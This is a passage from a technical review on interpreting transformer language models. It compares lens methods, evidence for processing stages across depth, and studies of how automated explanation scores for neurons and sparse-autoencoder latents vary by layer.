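The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a layer with a negative term lowers the loss. Training pushes down the sum of these terms across layers, but a few layers could account for the whole decrease, so researchers have to measure whether every layer contributes.

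Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's addition and the gradient in Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. In each of the 32 layers, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but they were far larger than chance would produce in vectors with 8.4 million entries.

This supports the claim that every layer helps a little, but it is much weaker evidence that the layers all do the same job. With a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of the addition's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest could differ between layers in any way. Layers with different jobs, such as joining the pieces of a word or suppressing an unlikely token, would probably each lower the loss slightly.

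*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as further support. When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. This could happen if their work overlaps with that of the missing component. The paper also warns that if later layers compensate, the damage from ablating a layer understates what that layer normally does.

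### The tuned lens

The logit lens decodes every intermediate state as if it used the same coordinates as the last layer, but Belrose and colleagues found that these states often don't. The later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. The directions that represent a feature can also change from layer to layer, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

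The resulting bias can be large. In EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens consistently gives some tokens too much probability. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differ from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens's correction, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, deals with both problems. The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of what the later layers would add, and the matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates. Belrose and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and train only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise

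$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_{>\ell}(h_\ell)$ is the model's own final prediction. They use this prediction as the target, instead of the token that really comes next, so that the lens has no incentive to learn things about the text that the model doesn't know.

Results from the tuned lens fit gradual refinement well. On a sample passage, the tuned lens produces interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens does not. Tuned-lens predictions generally converge smoothly on the model's final prediction, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. A correction trained on one layer also usually works on nearby layers with only a modest rise in perplexity.

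### Is the slow start an artefact?

Lad and colleagues based their case for a feature-engineering stage partly on the logit lens, which shows little progress towards a prediction in the first half of the model. Results from the tuned lens suggest that much of this apparent lack of progress arises because earlier layers use different coordinates from the final layer.

For *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the tuned lens already ranks the final token first at about 20–35% of positions, compared with about 1% for the logit lens. In the long middle part, the tuned lens reaches about 56% and the logit lens only 3–10%. The logit lens improves to 30–50% in the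 last fifth.

The best defence of the stage account is that the tuned lens may produce predictions the model has not made yet. After one layer, the state contains little more than the current token and some information about its neighbours. The lens's linear map could still learn which token most often follows the current one, and that guess would be right fairly often. Training the lens to match the model's output does not prevent this, because the output also correlates with the current token.

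Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic report a related problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They find that when a model works something out without writing down the steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output and miss the steps in between.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased from the model's state the directions that most influence the lens's prediction. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. But layer 18 is three quarters of the way through that model, and in a related test on Pythia 160M, changes to the lens's prediction matched changes to the model's output less closely in earlier layers. Evidence from the tuned lens is therefore least certain in the earlier layers, where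 the two views disagree most.

### A change halfway through a larger model

The most cited evidence that depth is a matter of degree compares two models of different depths. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. For each pair, they measured the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f_{lm}(h_m^{\text{1.5B}})\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}}\rVert_2}$$

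where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one, which does the same kind of computation in finer steps.

Iterative inference predicts this result, but so does any stage account in which each stage takes up a fixed share of the layers. The result is more useful as a reason to compare explanation scores at equal relative depth, at least within a model family.

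Their other experiments suggest that the two halves of the model behave differently. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems and compared what each layer adds with the stream it adds to. In the first half, the length of each addition is a fairly constant fraction of the stream's length. This fraction drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The direction of the additions changes at the same point. They tend to point against the stream and erase part of it through most of the first half, then tend to strengthen what is already there in the second.

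Skipping layers shows the same split. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of the model, it changed what later layers computed, including at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected later tokens, although it still mattered for the current prediction. The logit lens's predictions also begin to approach the model's final prediction about halfway through the model.

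This strengthens the stage account's reply about the slow start. The logit lens may understate how much the first half predicts, but the pace changes at the same point as several measurements that don't use a lens. The second half, however, largely fits iterative inference, since its layers work mostly independently to refine one prediction. The simplest reading is that the first half gathers and combines information and the second half gradually refines the prediction, which gives one boundary instead of the four-stage account's three. Ten maths problems are a small sample, though the researchers report the main results for other Llama and Qwen models too.

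### Layers that undo each other's work

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers often partly cancel each other, whereas gradual refinement suggests that each layer builds on the ones before it. For each token, they computed the cosine between $c_i$ and $c_{i+1}$, where $c_i$ is the total contribution of layer $i$'s attention and MLP. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average was about −0.2 in the models that show the effect, and some pairs of layers reached −0.4. If two contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Unrelated vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would rarely have a cosine further from zero than 0.03. The contributions of layers that are not adjacent mostly point in unrelated directions or reinforce each other.

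The effect appears in five of seven open model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. GPT-2 and Phi don't show it, possibly because both use dropout. The effect develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent correction 5% of the way through training, some by 21%, and more after that. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which fits the finding that the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tends to erase part of the stream.

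In a fuller 2026 version of the paper, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many pairs of adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B oppose each other on each token. The average was 12.4 for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts, perhaps because their meaning depends heavily on context. They also changed one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusts its correction to match.

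In the "propose-and-reject" interpretation, a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. This is compatible with the loss argument, since both steps can lower the loss slightly. It is harder to reconcile with the simpler idea that information only accumulates in the residual stream.

This correction also complicates deletion experiments. Unlike self-repair, which happens when researchers damage a model, it happens whenever the model runs, so deleting a layer also changes the correction that would have followed. If the deletion does little harm, the layer may have been unimportant, another layer may have compensated for it, or the next layer may normally cancel much of its effect. The deletion and swap results of Lad and colleagues come from GPT-2, which lacks the effect, and Pythia, which was not one of the seven families, so they may not carry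 over to newer models.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that their finding also helps explain why descriptions of dictionary latents are often unspecific. A latent may represent a candidate that the next layer often rejects. It would then fire on many passages where the feature doesn't apply, and an explainer would struggle to say what those passages have in common. If this lowers explanation scores, the effect should be greatest in the first two thirds of a Llama or Gemma model and absent from GPT-2. Interpretability would then vary across layers for a reason that doesn't depend on the four stages.

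### Three phases, one of which stretches

Lombardo and colleagues used their tuned lenses for more than reading predictions. At each layer, they identified the directions in the stream along which the lens makes its largest corrections. They then compared these directions between adjacent layers with the score

$$\text{RSS}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

where the $\theta_r$ are the angles between the two sets of $k$ directions. The score is 1 if adjacent layers use the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal.

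In all eight models, the score rises, stays nearly level and then falls, so Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers into three phases. In the first, which covers about 20% of the layers on average, the model writes many candidate tokens into the stream at once. In the second (about 59%), one candidate gradually strengthens relative to the others. In the third (about 21%), large updates turn that candidate into a form that the unembedding can decode.

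Only the middle phase grows much in deeper models. For every ten layers added to a Qwen model, the first phase gains about one, the middle phase about nine and the last phase none. In OLMo, the middle phase gains about six. This conflicts with the idea that deeper models are uniformly stretched versions of shallower ones, even though Csordás and colleagues also used Qwen 2.5. If the last phase always took six layers, it would start 75% of the way through a 24-layer model but 87.5% of the way through a 48-layer one. A change in explanation scores tied to that phase would appear at different relative depths, and averaging models by relative depth would blur it.

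The boundaries are less certain than the overall shape. The procedure places one breakpoint in each half of the model, so it would find two even in a perfectly smooth curve that rises and then falls, and it could not find a single change at the midpoint. Smooth curves fit the scores well. The accuracy of the tuned lens rises continuously through all three phases, with no jump at either boundary. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations and that they did not intervene on the models.

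### Which layers hold content that a model can put into words

The Anthropic researchers built a different lens to find concepts that a model is in a position to verbalise, whether or not it is about to do so. They change the state at layer $\ell$ very slightly and calculate how this affects the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaged over positions and a thousand prompts, the effects form one matrix per layer:

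$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the Jacobian lens, which reduces to the logit lens if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the Jacobian lens differs from the tuned lens mainly in that its matrix comes from the model's own local behaviour, not from training on a decoding task.

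In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers it showed the next token of the copied sentence. "Nine" and "seven" are not guesses at the next token, so the middle layers do more than refine the next-token prediction. A supporter of iterative inference could reply that the layers lower the loss on all future tokens, but then almost any useful computation counts as refinement, and the view no longer implies that layers differ only in degree.

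In Sonnet 4.5, the lens finds coherent content of this kind from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers are mostly the next token. Several measurements change at around the same depths, including how concentrated the readout is on a few tokens and how long a concept persists across tokens. The researchers note that the transition is more gradual in some models. They also sampled only 25 layers, which makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

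Those measurements all use the lens, so the early boundary could be the depth at which the lens starts to work. To check, the researchers placed a blend of two countries' embeddings after text such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They gradually changed the proportions and measured where the resulting state lay between the states each country produced on its own. In early layers, the state followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% depth onwards, it stayed close to one country's state or the other's and switched abruptly between them. This test doesn't use the lens, and it supports a real change at that depth, though only for country names.

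The finding has limited relevance to explanation scores, because most of what a model represents is not verbalisable. The verbalisable part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder latents align with it. Most of the rest consists of low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that the Jacobian lens, like the other lenses, mainly reads single tokens, so it may miss concepts that span several tokens.

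### A slope or steps in the explanation scores

The studies place their boundaries at different depths.

| Study | Models | What changes | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia and others | Prediction neurons appear; suppression neurons later take over | About 50% and 90% |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Layers add less and start to strengthen the stream | About 50% |
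| Lombardo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 | Adjacent layers' readout directions settle, then diverge | About 20% and 79% |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verbalisable content appears, then gives way to the next token | About 38% and 92% |

Researchers broadly agree that the last layers differ from the rest. Csordás and colleagues also found that contributions grow again there. The earlier change occurs anywhere from 20% to 50% of the way through the layers, perhaps because different properties change at different depths.

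A strict version of iterative inference predicts that explanation scores change smoothly with depth, so an abrupt change at the same depth in many models would be evidence against it. The four-stage account predicts changes near the middle and near the end, though these could be gradual if the boundaries between stages are fuzzy. Given the evidence so far, gradual shifts in the trend seem more likely than a perfectly steady change or abrupt jumps, because predictions improve continuously but the way layers improve them changes.

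The results will also depend on which units researchers score. Dictionaries trained on the residual stream at neighbouring layers cover nearly the same content, so their latents should get similar scores even if the two layers do very different jobs. A gradual change in those scores would therefore be weak evidence against stages. Scores for neurons and transcoder latents could change abruptly from one layer to the next, so they are better for detecting a boundary between stages.

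## How explanation scores change with depth

The idea that later layers are harder to explain came from a study of GPT-2 XL. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored explanations of every neuron in the model, and the scores fell with depth. Later studies looked at other models, and often at dictionary latents instead of neurons. Some of their score curves dip and then recover with depth, one peaks in the middle layers, and one is nearly flat.

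### Falling scores in GPT-2 XL and BERT

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. The OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through it, gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, and scored the resulting explanation by simulation. Atkinson and Feucht summarise the scores as generally low, and lower still in deeper layers. Scores were higher when the test text mixed passages that strongly activated a neuron with random ones, but the average in layer 10 was still only 0.147. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total, so the decline with depth is mostly from poor explanations to worse ones.

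Scores may not fall steadily either. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average of the OpenAI scores as 0.151. Layer 10 is only a fifth of the way through GPT-2 XL, so if scores fell evenly from the first layer to the last, its score should have been well above that average. Either most of the fall happens before layer 10, or the layer 10 figure and the average come from different samples of neurons.

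Scores also dropped sharply as the model under study got larger. OpenAI tentatively attributed this to later layers being harder to explain, but that explains the drop only if difficulty depends on how many layers come before a neuron. If difficulty depends on relative depth instead, a model with twice as many layers has the same scores at each relative depth, so its average score stays the same. Since layers of different models match best at equal relative depth, at least within the Qwen family, the drop with size probably has another cause as well.

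A layer whose neurons score badly on average can still contain other directions that score well. In layer 10, the team searched activation space for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, adjusting each one to raise its score. These directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the original neurons, though this figure is inflated because the search optimised the score itself.

Atkinson and Feucht describe another early result in which explanation scores got worse in later layers. It comes from applying a method called SASC to "transformer factors", a forerunner of dictionary latents, in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. A language model wrote new text to fit each explanation, and the score was the number of standard deviations by which this text raised the factor's activation. The early evidence for a decline therefore extends beyond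 neurons and GPT-2.

The OpenAI scores are higher in the early layers, where Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress interpreting neurons by hand. Both results can be right, because Elhage and colleagues were looking for neurons with one clear meaning, while the OpenAI score is a correlation, so an explanation that covers only part of what a neuron does can still score above zero.

### A dip and recovery in Llama 3.1 8B

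Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, repeated the exercise on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer and larger model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Because the neurons are gated, the researchers described their positive and negative activations separately, which gives 28,672 descriptions per layer.

The researchers changed both the model and the procedure. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each side of a neuron. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then simulated the activations from each candidate, and the researchers kept the candidate whose simulated activations correlated best with the actual ones. The test text for each neuron was the 20 held-out passages with the strongest activations and five random ones.

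The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, and then rises again, so this model's late layers are not the hardest to explain. The researchers found the same trend with two other explainers on a sample of 2,000 neurons, which suggests the curve isn't specific to one explainer. This evidence is limited, though, because one of the two was GPT-4o-mini without the fine-tuning and the other had learned from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions.

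In most layers of GPT-2 XL the most common scores were close to zero, while in Llama they are close to 0.5 or above it. Much of this difference comes from the simulator, so it doesn't all reflect progress since 2023. On 100 random neurons, the descriptions averaged 0.61 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 with a larger Llama model that the researchers only prompted. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared directly. Scores within a study can still show which layers did better, assuming the simulator is about equally good at simulating neurons from every depth.

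A human expert also wrote descriptions for the 100 neurons, with several attempts at each, and averaged a score of 0.55. The expert tended to do badly on the same neurons as the automated explainer. This makes it more likely that some neurons are hard for anyone to describe from the passages that activate them most strongly, and that low scores don't only reflect a weakness of GPT-4o-mini.

In layers 14 to 18, around the middle of the model, and in the last two layers, scores cluster around two separate values, which the averages don't show. If half the neurons in a layer scored 0.8 and the other half 0.3, the average would be 0.55, although no neuron would score close to that. The average would be higher in a layer with a few more neurons in the higher group, even if the two groups still scored 0.8 and 0.3. A rise in the average after layer 11 could therefore come from a larger share of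 high-scoring neurons or from higher scores across the whole layer.

A neuron's score can depend heavily on the number of attempts at describing it, as one example from the last layer shows. Choi and colleagues print five candidate descriptions of neuron 8883 in layer 31. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scores 0.01, while a description that lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scores 0.86. The other three score between 0.04 and 0.28. With a single attempt, this neuron would most likely have counted as inexplicable, although its strongest activations follow a simple spelling pattern. If late neurons more often need several attempts to get a good description, a pipeline with one attempt per neuron would produce lower scores in late layers than a pipeline with 25. This might account for part of the difference from GPT-2 XL, but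 nobody has rescored that model with the newer method.

### Dictionary latents: low early scores, then a plateau

Measuring latents at every depth requires a dictionary for every layer. In 2024, two public collections made this much easier: Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues scored latents from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by detection and fuzzing. They found that latents in the earliest layers scored lower, and that scores stayed about the same through the rest of the model.

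Paulo and colleagues picked eight latents at random from those active on one sentence in several layers. A latent in layer 5 has the explanation "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", with a detection score of 0.95. One in layer 0 scores 0.68. Its explanation is proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which would cover a large share of any text. Another latent in that layer fires on adjectives for expertise, such as "experienced" and "skilled", and scores 0.88. A latent in layer 40, near the end of the model, scores only 0.63. Eight examples can't establish a trend with depth, and scores differ by 0.20 within layer 0 alone.

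The plateau is less surprising for dictionaries trained on the residual stream, because dictionaries at neighbouring layers cover nearly the same content. To measure this overlap, Paulo and colleagues used decoder weights to match each latent in one layer's dictionary to its closest counterpart in another's. They then converted the explanations into vectors and compared the matched pairs. Explanations from neighbouring layers were more similar for the residual stream than for MLP outputs. Dictionaries trained on MLP outputs also had slightly lower explanation scores overall.

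Latents scored much higher than neurons in the same tests, and neurons scored only slightly higher than the latents of an autoencoder with random weights. When nearly all the neurons in a layer score close to that baseline, their scores can't fall much further with depth, so the same pipeline could detect a decline for latents but miss one for neurons.

### Five depths in Gemma 2 9B

*SAEExplainer* is a language model trained to explain latents, using the latents' activations to decide which explanations to prefer. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports results for Gemma 2 9B at layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37, which are roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the way through the model. The dictionaries cover the residual stream and have about 16,000 latents per layer.

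All three scores are highest at 30% depth and clearly lower at 50%. Towards the end, the input-side score recovers and stays above 80%, while the output-side score keeps falling and is lowest at 90%. The paper concludes that latents in the middle are "inherently more difficult to articulate", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one layer. The samples are 20 percentage points apart, so the dip might be specific to layer 20 or its dictionary, and scores at layers 18 and 22 might be different.

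The result is hard to reconcile with the plateau that Paulo and colleagues found, since both studies used Gemma 2 9B and overlapping sets of dictionaries. The two studies used different explainers and tests, so the method must partly determine the shape of at least one of the two curves.

### How revision changes the curve

A second 2026 study, *From Input to Output*, shows such an effect of method directly. An automated agent writes an explanation for a latent, tests it, and revises it over several rounds. The Functional score, a rating of how well the final explanation captures the latent's function, is 3.94 at layers 0 and 18 and 4.28 at layer 24, the sampled layer closest to the output.

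Before revision, layer 18 scored 2.62, and revision improved its score more than any other layer's. Layer 0 ended at the same score as layer 18 after a smaller improvement, so it must have started above 2.62, and layer 24 must have started above 2.96. The first-attempt scores therefore dip at layer 18. After revision, layer 18 no longer scores below layer 0.

Layer 18 may have gained so much because many of its latents respond to more abstract meanings. Latents at layer 0 often respond to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, and those at layer 6 to associations between words. An explainer could plausibly recognise capital letters at once but need to test a few alternatives before finding the right description of an abstract theme. In that case, a low first score would reflect how long the search takes more than whether a good description exists. However, the Functional score is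 not purely an input-side score, so this is only indirect evidence about the detection and simulation curves.

### A peak in the middle of Gemma 2 2B

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, measured interpretability without any written explanations. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 well-known subjects, with the two stories in a pair describing opposites. One story is about an immensely powerful computer, for example, and its partner is about a device that can't add two numbers. The language model reads both stories, and an autoencoder turns each into a vector of average latent activations, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Two further vectors measure how much each latent differs between the stories and how far its response to this subject departs from the average over all subjects:

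$$C = |V_1 - V_2| \qquad D = |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$$

where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all the pairs. The interpretability score combines the largest entry of each vector with a penalty for having many active latents:

$$\text{score} = \max(C) + \max(D) - 0.25 \times \text{sparsity}$$

Gulko and colleagues applied this to residual-stream dictionaries with 16,000 latents each, at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Layers 10 and 15 scored highest. The model has 26 layers, so the peak is somewhere between about 40% and 60% of the way through.

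This measurement differs from an explanation score in that it gives each dictionary a single number. Most of what each pair of stories contributes to that number comes from the two largest entries, which belong to at most two latents. Averaging over a whole story also favours latents that track its subject. A latent that responds to commas, or one that fires briefly to rule out an unlikely next word, would barely affect the result, even if it were easy to describe. The peak is good evidence that the middle layers separate subjects most clearly, but it doesn't show that a typical latent there is the easiest to explain.

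Gulko and colleagues support their measure by comparing it with SAEBench, an established set of tests for sparse autoencoders that includes explanation scores from a language model. Their rankings of 48 dictionaries have a correlation of 0.71. But at least 46 of these dictionaries come from layer 12 and differ in design or size. The comparison therefore supports using the measure to choose between dictionaries at one layer, but it doesn't show whether the measure ranks layers correctly.

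### Similar scores across eight models

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) contains the broadest recent set of measurements, although its main question is how the latents active on a noun change when an adjective comes before it. Latents for shovels often switch off when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", even though they should presumably stay active. Typically, between 20 and 60% of the noun's latents switch off, and the share often grows with depth.

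Bolik and colleagues used the SAEBench procedure to test whether the lost latents were unusually hard to explain. In this form of detection, GPT-4o-mini writes and tests the explanations, and the score is the share of correct answers. The researchers scored up to 100 lost, 100 surviving and 100 random latents at each of four depths, about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through the model. They did this for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

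Lost latents tend to score slightly lower, but the three groups overlap heavily, and Bolik and colleagues report no trend over depth. Only the random latents matter for depth, since the other two groups contain only latents that respond to certain nouns. A sample of 100 latents per layer would reveal a large gradient but could miss a small one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed figure), the standard error is 0.015 for each layer's average and about 0.02 for the difference between two layers. Two layers would therefore have to differ by about 0.04 for us to distinguish the difference from chance. The study also leaves out the first quarter of each model, where Paulo and colleagues found the low scores.

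### Rising scores in an image classifier

Image classifiers make a useful comparison because their layers also progress from simple features to complex ones. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, tested explanations of neurons in ResNet18, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They took 50 random neurons from each of four successive blocks of layers and from the output layer. An image generator then drew pictures from each neuron's explanation, and the researchers compared the neuron's activations on those pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of their scores is

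$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a < b}{|A_0| \times |A_1|}$$

where $a$ is an activation from the set $A_0$ for ordinary photographs and $b$ one from the set $A_1$ for generated pictures. It is 1 if every generated picture activates the neuron more than every photograph does, and about 0.5 for an explanation that has nothing to do with the neuron. The other score is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation on ordinary photographs.

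Scores mostly rose towards the output for all four explanation methods tested, more clearly in the second measure than in AUC. Kopf and colleagues suggest that low-level visual patterns are hard to put into words. For example, a neuron may consistently detect a certain texture at a certain angle and still have no short name.

The training task probably raises explanation scores near the output. Each output neuron of ResNet18 stands for a category that people have already named, such as "coffee mug". When Kopf and colleagues used these category names as the explanations, the average AUC was 0.98. Neurons just before the output feed directly into the output neurons, so category names are likely to fit many of them too. Two of the four explanation methods also choose their words from lists that include the category names.

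Late neurons in an image classifier have a further advantage over those in a language model, because a label such as "coffee mug" describes both the photograph and the network's output. In a language model, the input and output need different descriptions, because the next token is not yet in the text. A late neuron that makes "mug" more likely may fire after "she filled her", "a chipped" and "his favourite", and a reader who sees only those passages might struggle to name what they share.

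If category names cause the rise, it should weaken in a network trained without them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) provides some evidence from DINO, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. On bird photographs, the explanation scores peaked before the last layer. According to the paper, this agrees with earlier results on sparse autoencoders, including those of Cunningham and colleagues (2023) on language models. But Kopf and colleagues also tested a DINO model, and their best explanation method reached an AUC of 0.95 for neurons in one of its late layers. Late units can evidently be easy to name even in a network trained without labels, though they may not be the easiest in that network.

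### No single gradient

| Study | Units | Score | Shape over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL neurons | Simulation | Falls |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | Simulation, best of 25 descriptions | Falls over the first third, then rises |
| Paulo and colleagues | Latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Detection and fuzzing | Low in early layers, then flat |
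| *SAEExplainer* | Gemma 2 9B latents | Input-side score | Highest at 30%, dips at 50%, recovers |
| *From Input to Output* | Latents at layers 0 to 24 | Functional score after revision | Equal at layers 0 and 18, higher at 24 |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B dictionaries | Contrast between stories | Highest around the middle |
| Bolik and colleagues | Latents in eight models | Choosing activating passages | No reported trend after the first quarter |
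| Kopf and colleagues | ResNet18 neurons | Generated images | Mostly rises |
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | DINO units | Explanation score | Highest before the last layer |

The neuron and latent results conflict most about a third of the way through the layers, where neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have their lowest average score and latents in Gemma 2 9B have their highest. These are different models, but the results also conflict in the early layers, where neuron scores start high and fall, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that latent scores start low. Neurons and latents may not follow the same trend with depth, and an explanation of one curve need not apply to the other.

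Scores for latents also disagree with one another, partly because researchers sampled different layers. The peak in Gemma 2 2B comes from layers at about 38% and 58% depth, on either side of the dip *SAEExplainer* found. A narrow dip would be consistent with both results, but the plateau is inconsistent with any dip.

The evidence against a general decline is stronger. Scores recover after the dip in Llama's neurons, the input-side score recovers in Gemma 2 9B, and the agent's explanations are best at the last layer tested. GPT-2 XL is the main case of a decline among models that predict the next token, but it is the oldest model and was explained with the simplest procedure. Any account of how scores change with depth has to allow for late layers that are as easy to describe as early ones, at least when the explainer gets more than one attempt.

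## The view that stages determine how explainable a layer is

The simplest way to connect the four stages to explanation scores is to say that layers with different jobs contain different kinds of unit, and that some kinds are easier to describe than others. The argument has four steps:

1. Layers at different depths do different jobs.
2. A layer's job determines what makes its units fire and what they write to the residual stream.
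3. Some of these triggers and effects are easier to put into words than others.
4. Explanation scores therefore change with depth as one stage gives way to the next.

The first step is the four-stage account itself, and Lad and colleagues stop there. They make no prediction about explanation scores.

The second step has some support. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector, but that is true at any depth, so it doesn't show that the pattern depends on the layer's job. Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons in GPT-2 provides better evidence. They compared five copies of the model trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they searched the other copies for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly over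 100 million tokens. The best matches tended to be at a similar depth, so what neurons respond to does depend on their depth. But only 1–5% of neurons had a close match in the other copies, so depth may determine the general kind of neuron without determining what any particular neuron does.

The last two steps are inferences. The fourth also needs an assumption about numbers, because the average score of layer $\ell$ is

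$$\bar{s}_\ell = \sum_c p_{\ell c}\, s_c$$

where $p_{\ell c}$ is the share of the layer's units that are of type $c$ and $s_c$ is the average score of that type. A type that is very hard to explain will barely lower the average if it is rare. Suppose that suppression neurons score 0.3 below the other neurons in their layer. In the Phi models, where they make up about 25% of a layer, they would lower the average by 0.075. In GPT-2, where they are five to eight times rarer, they would lower it by only 0.01 or so. Yet GPT-2 XL is the language model with the clearest decline in scores, and none of the score curves described so far comes from a Phi model.

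### A prediction for each stage

The table shows the input-side score one would expect for the typical unit of each stage if the argument is right and the explainer sees only passages on which the unit fires.

| Stage | Typical unit | What makes it fire | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Token or n-gram detector | The end of a particular word or phrase | High with one trigger, low with many | High |
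| Feature engineering | Contextual or semantic feature | A language, topic or meaning | High for broad contexts, lower for fine distinctions | Fairly high |
| Prediction ensembling | Unit that promotes a next token | Unlike contexts with the same likely continuation | Low | Low to middling |
| Residual sharpening | Unit that suppresses tokens or adjusts confidence | Contexts in which the model would otherwise overrate a token or be too confident | Lowest | Lowest |

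(An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, such as the two-token phrase "social security".)

Neurons and latents differ most in the first row. A dictionary can separate several phrases that share one neuron, but it can't make a late unit's triggers resemble each other if they have only the next word in common. On this view, latents' advantage over neurons should shrink towards the end of the model. The decline should also be weaker for autoencoders on the residual stream than for transcoders, because the stream near the output still contains features that earlier layers wrote.

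Measured scores fit the table poorly. Neuron scores fall with depth in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama 3.1 8B they recover after the first third of the layers. Latents score lowest in the earliest layers, where the table puts them highest. At least one step of the argument must be wrong or incomplete. Studies of what units respond to at each depth, most of them from 2020 to 2024, help identify which step.

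### Shallow patterns below, semantic ones above

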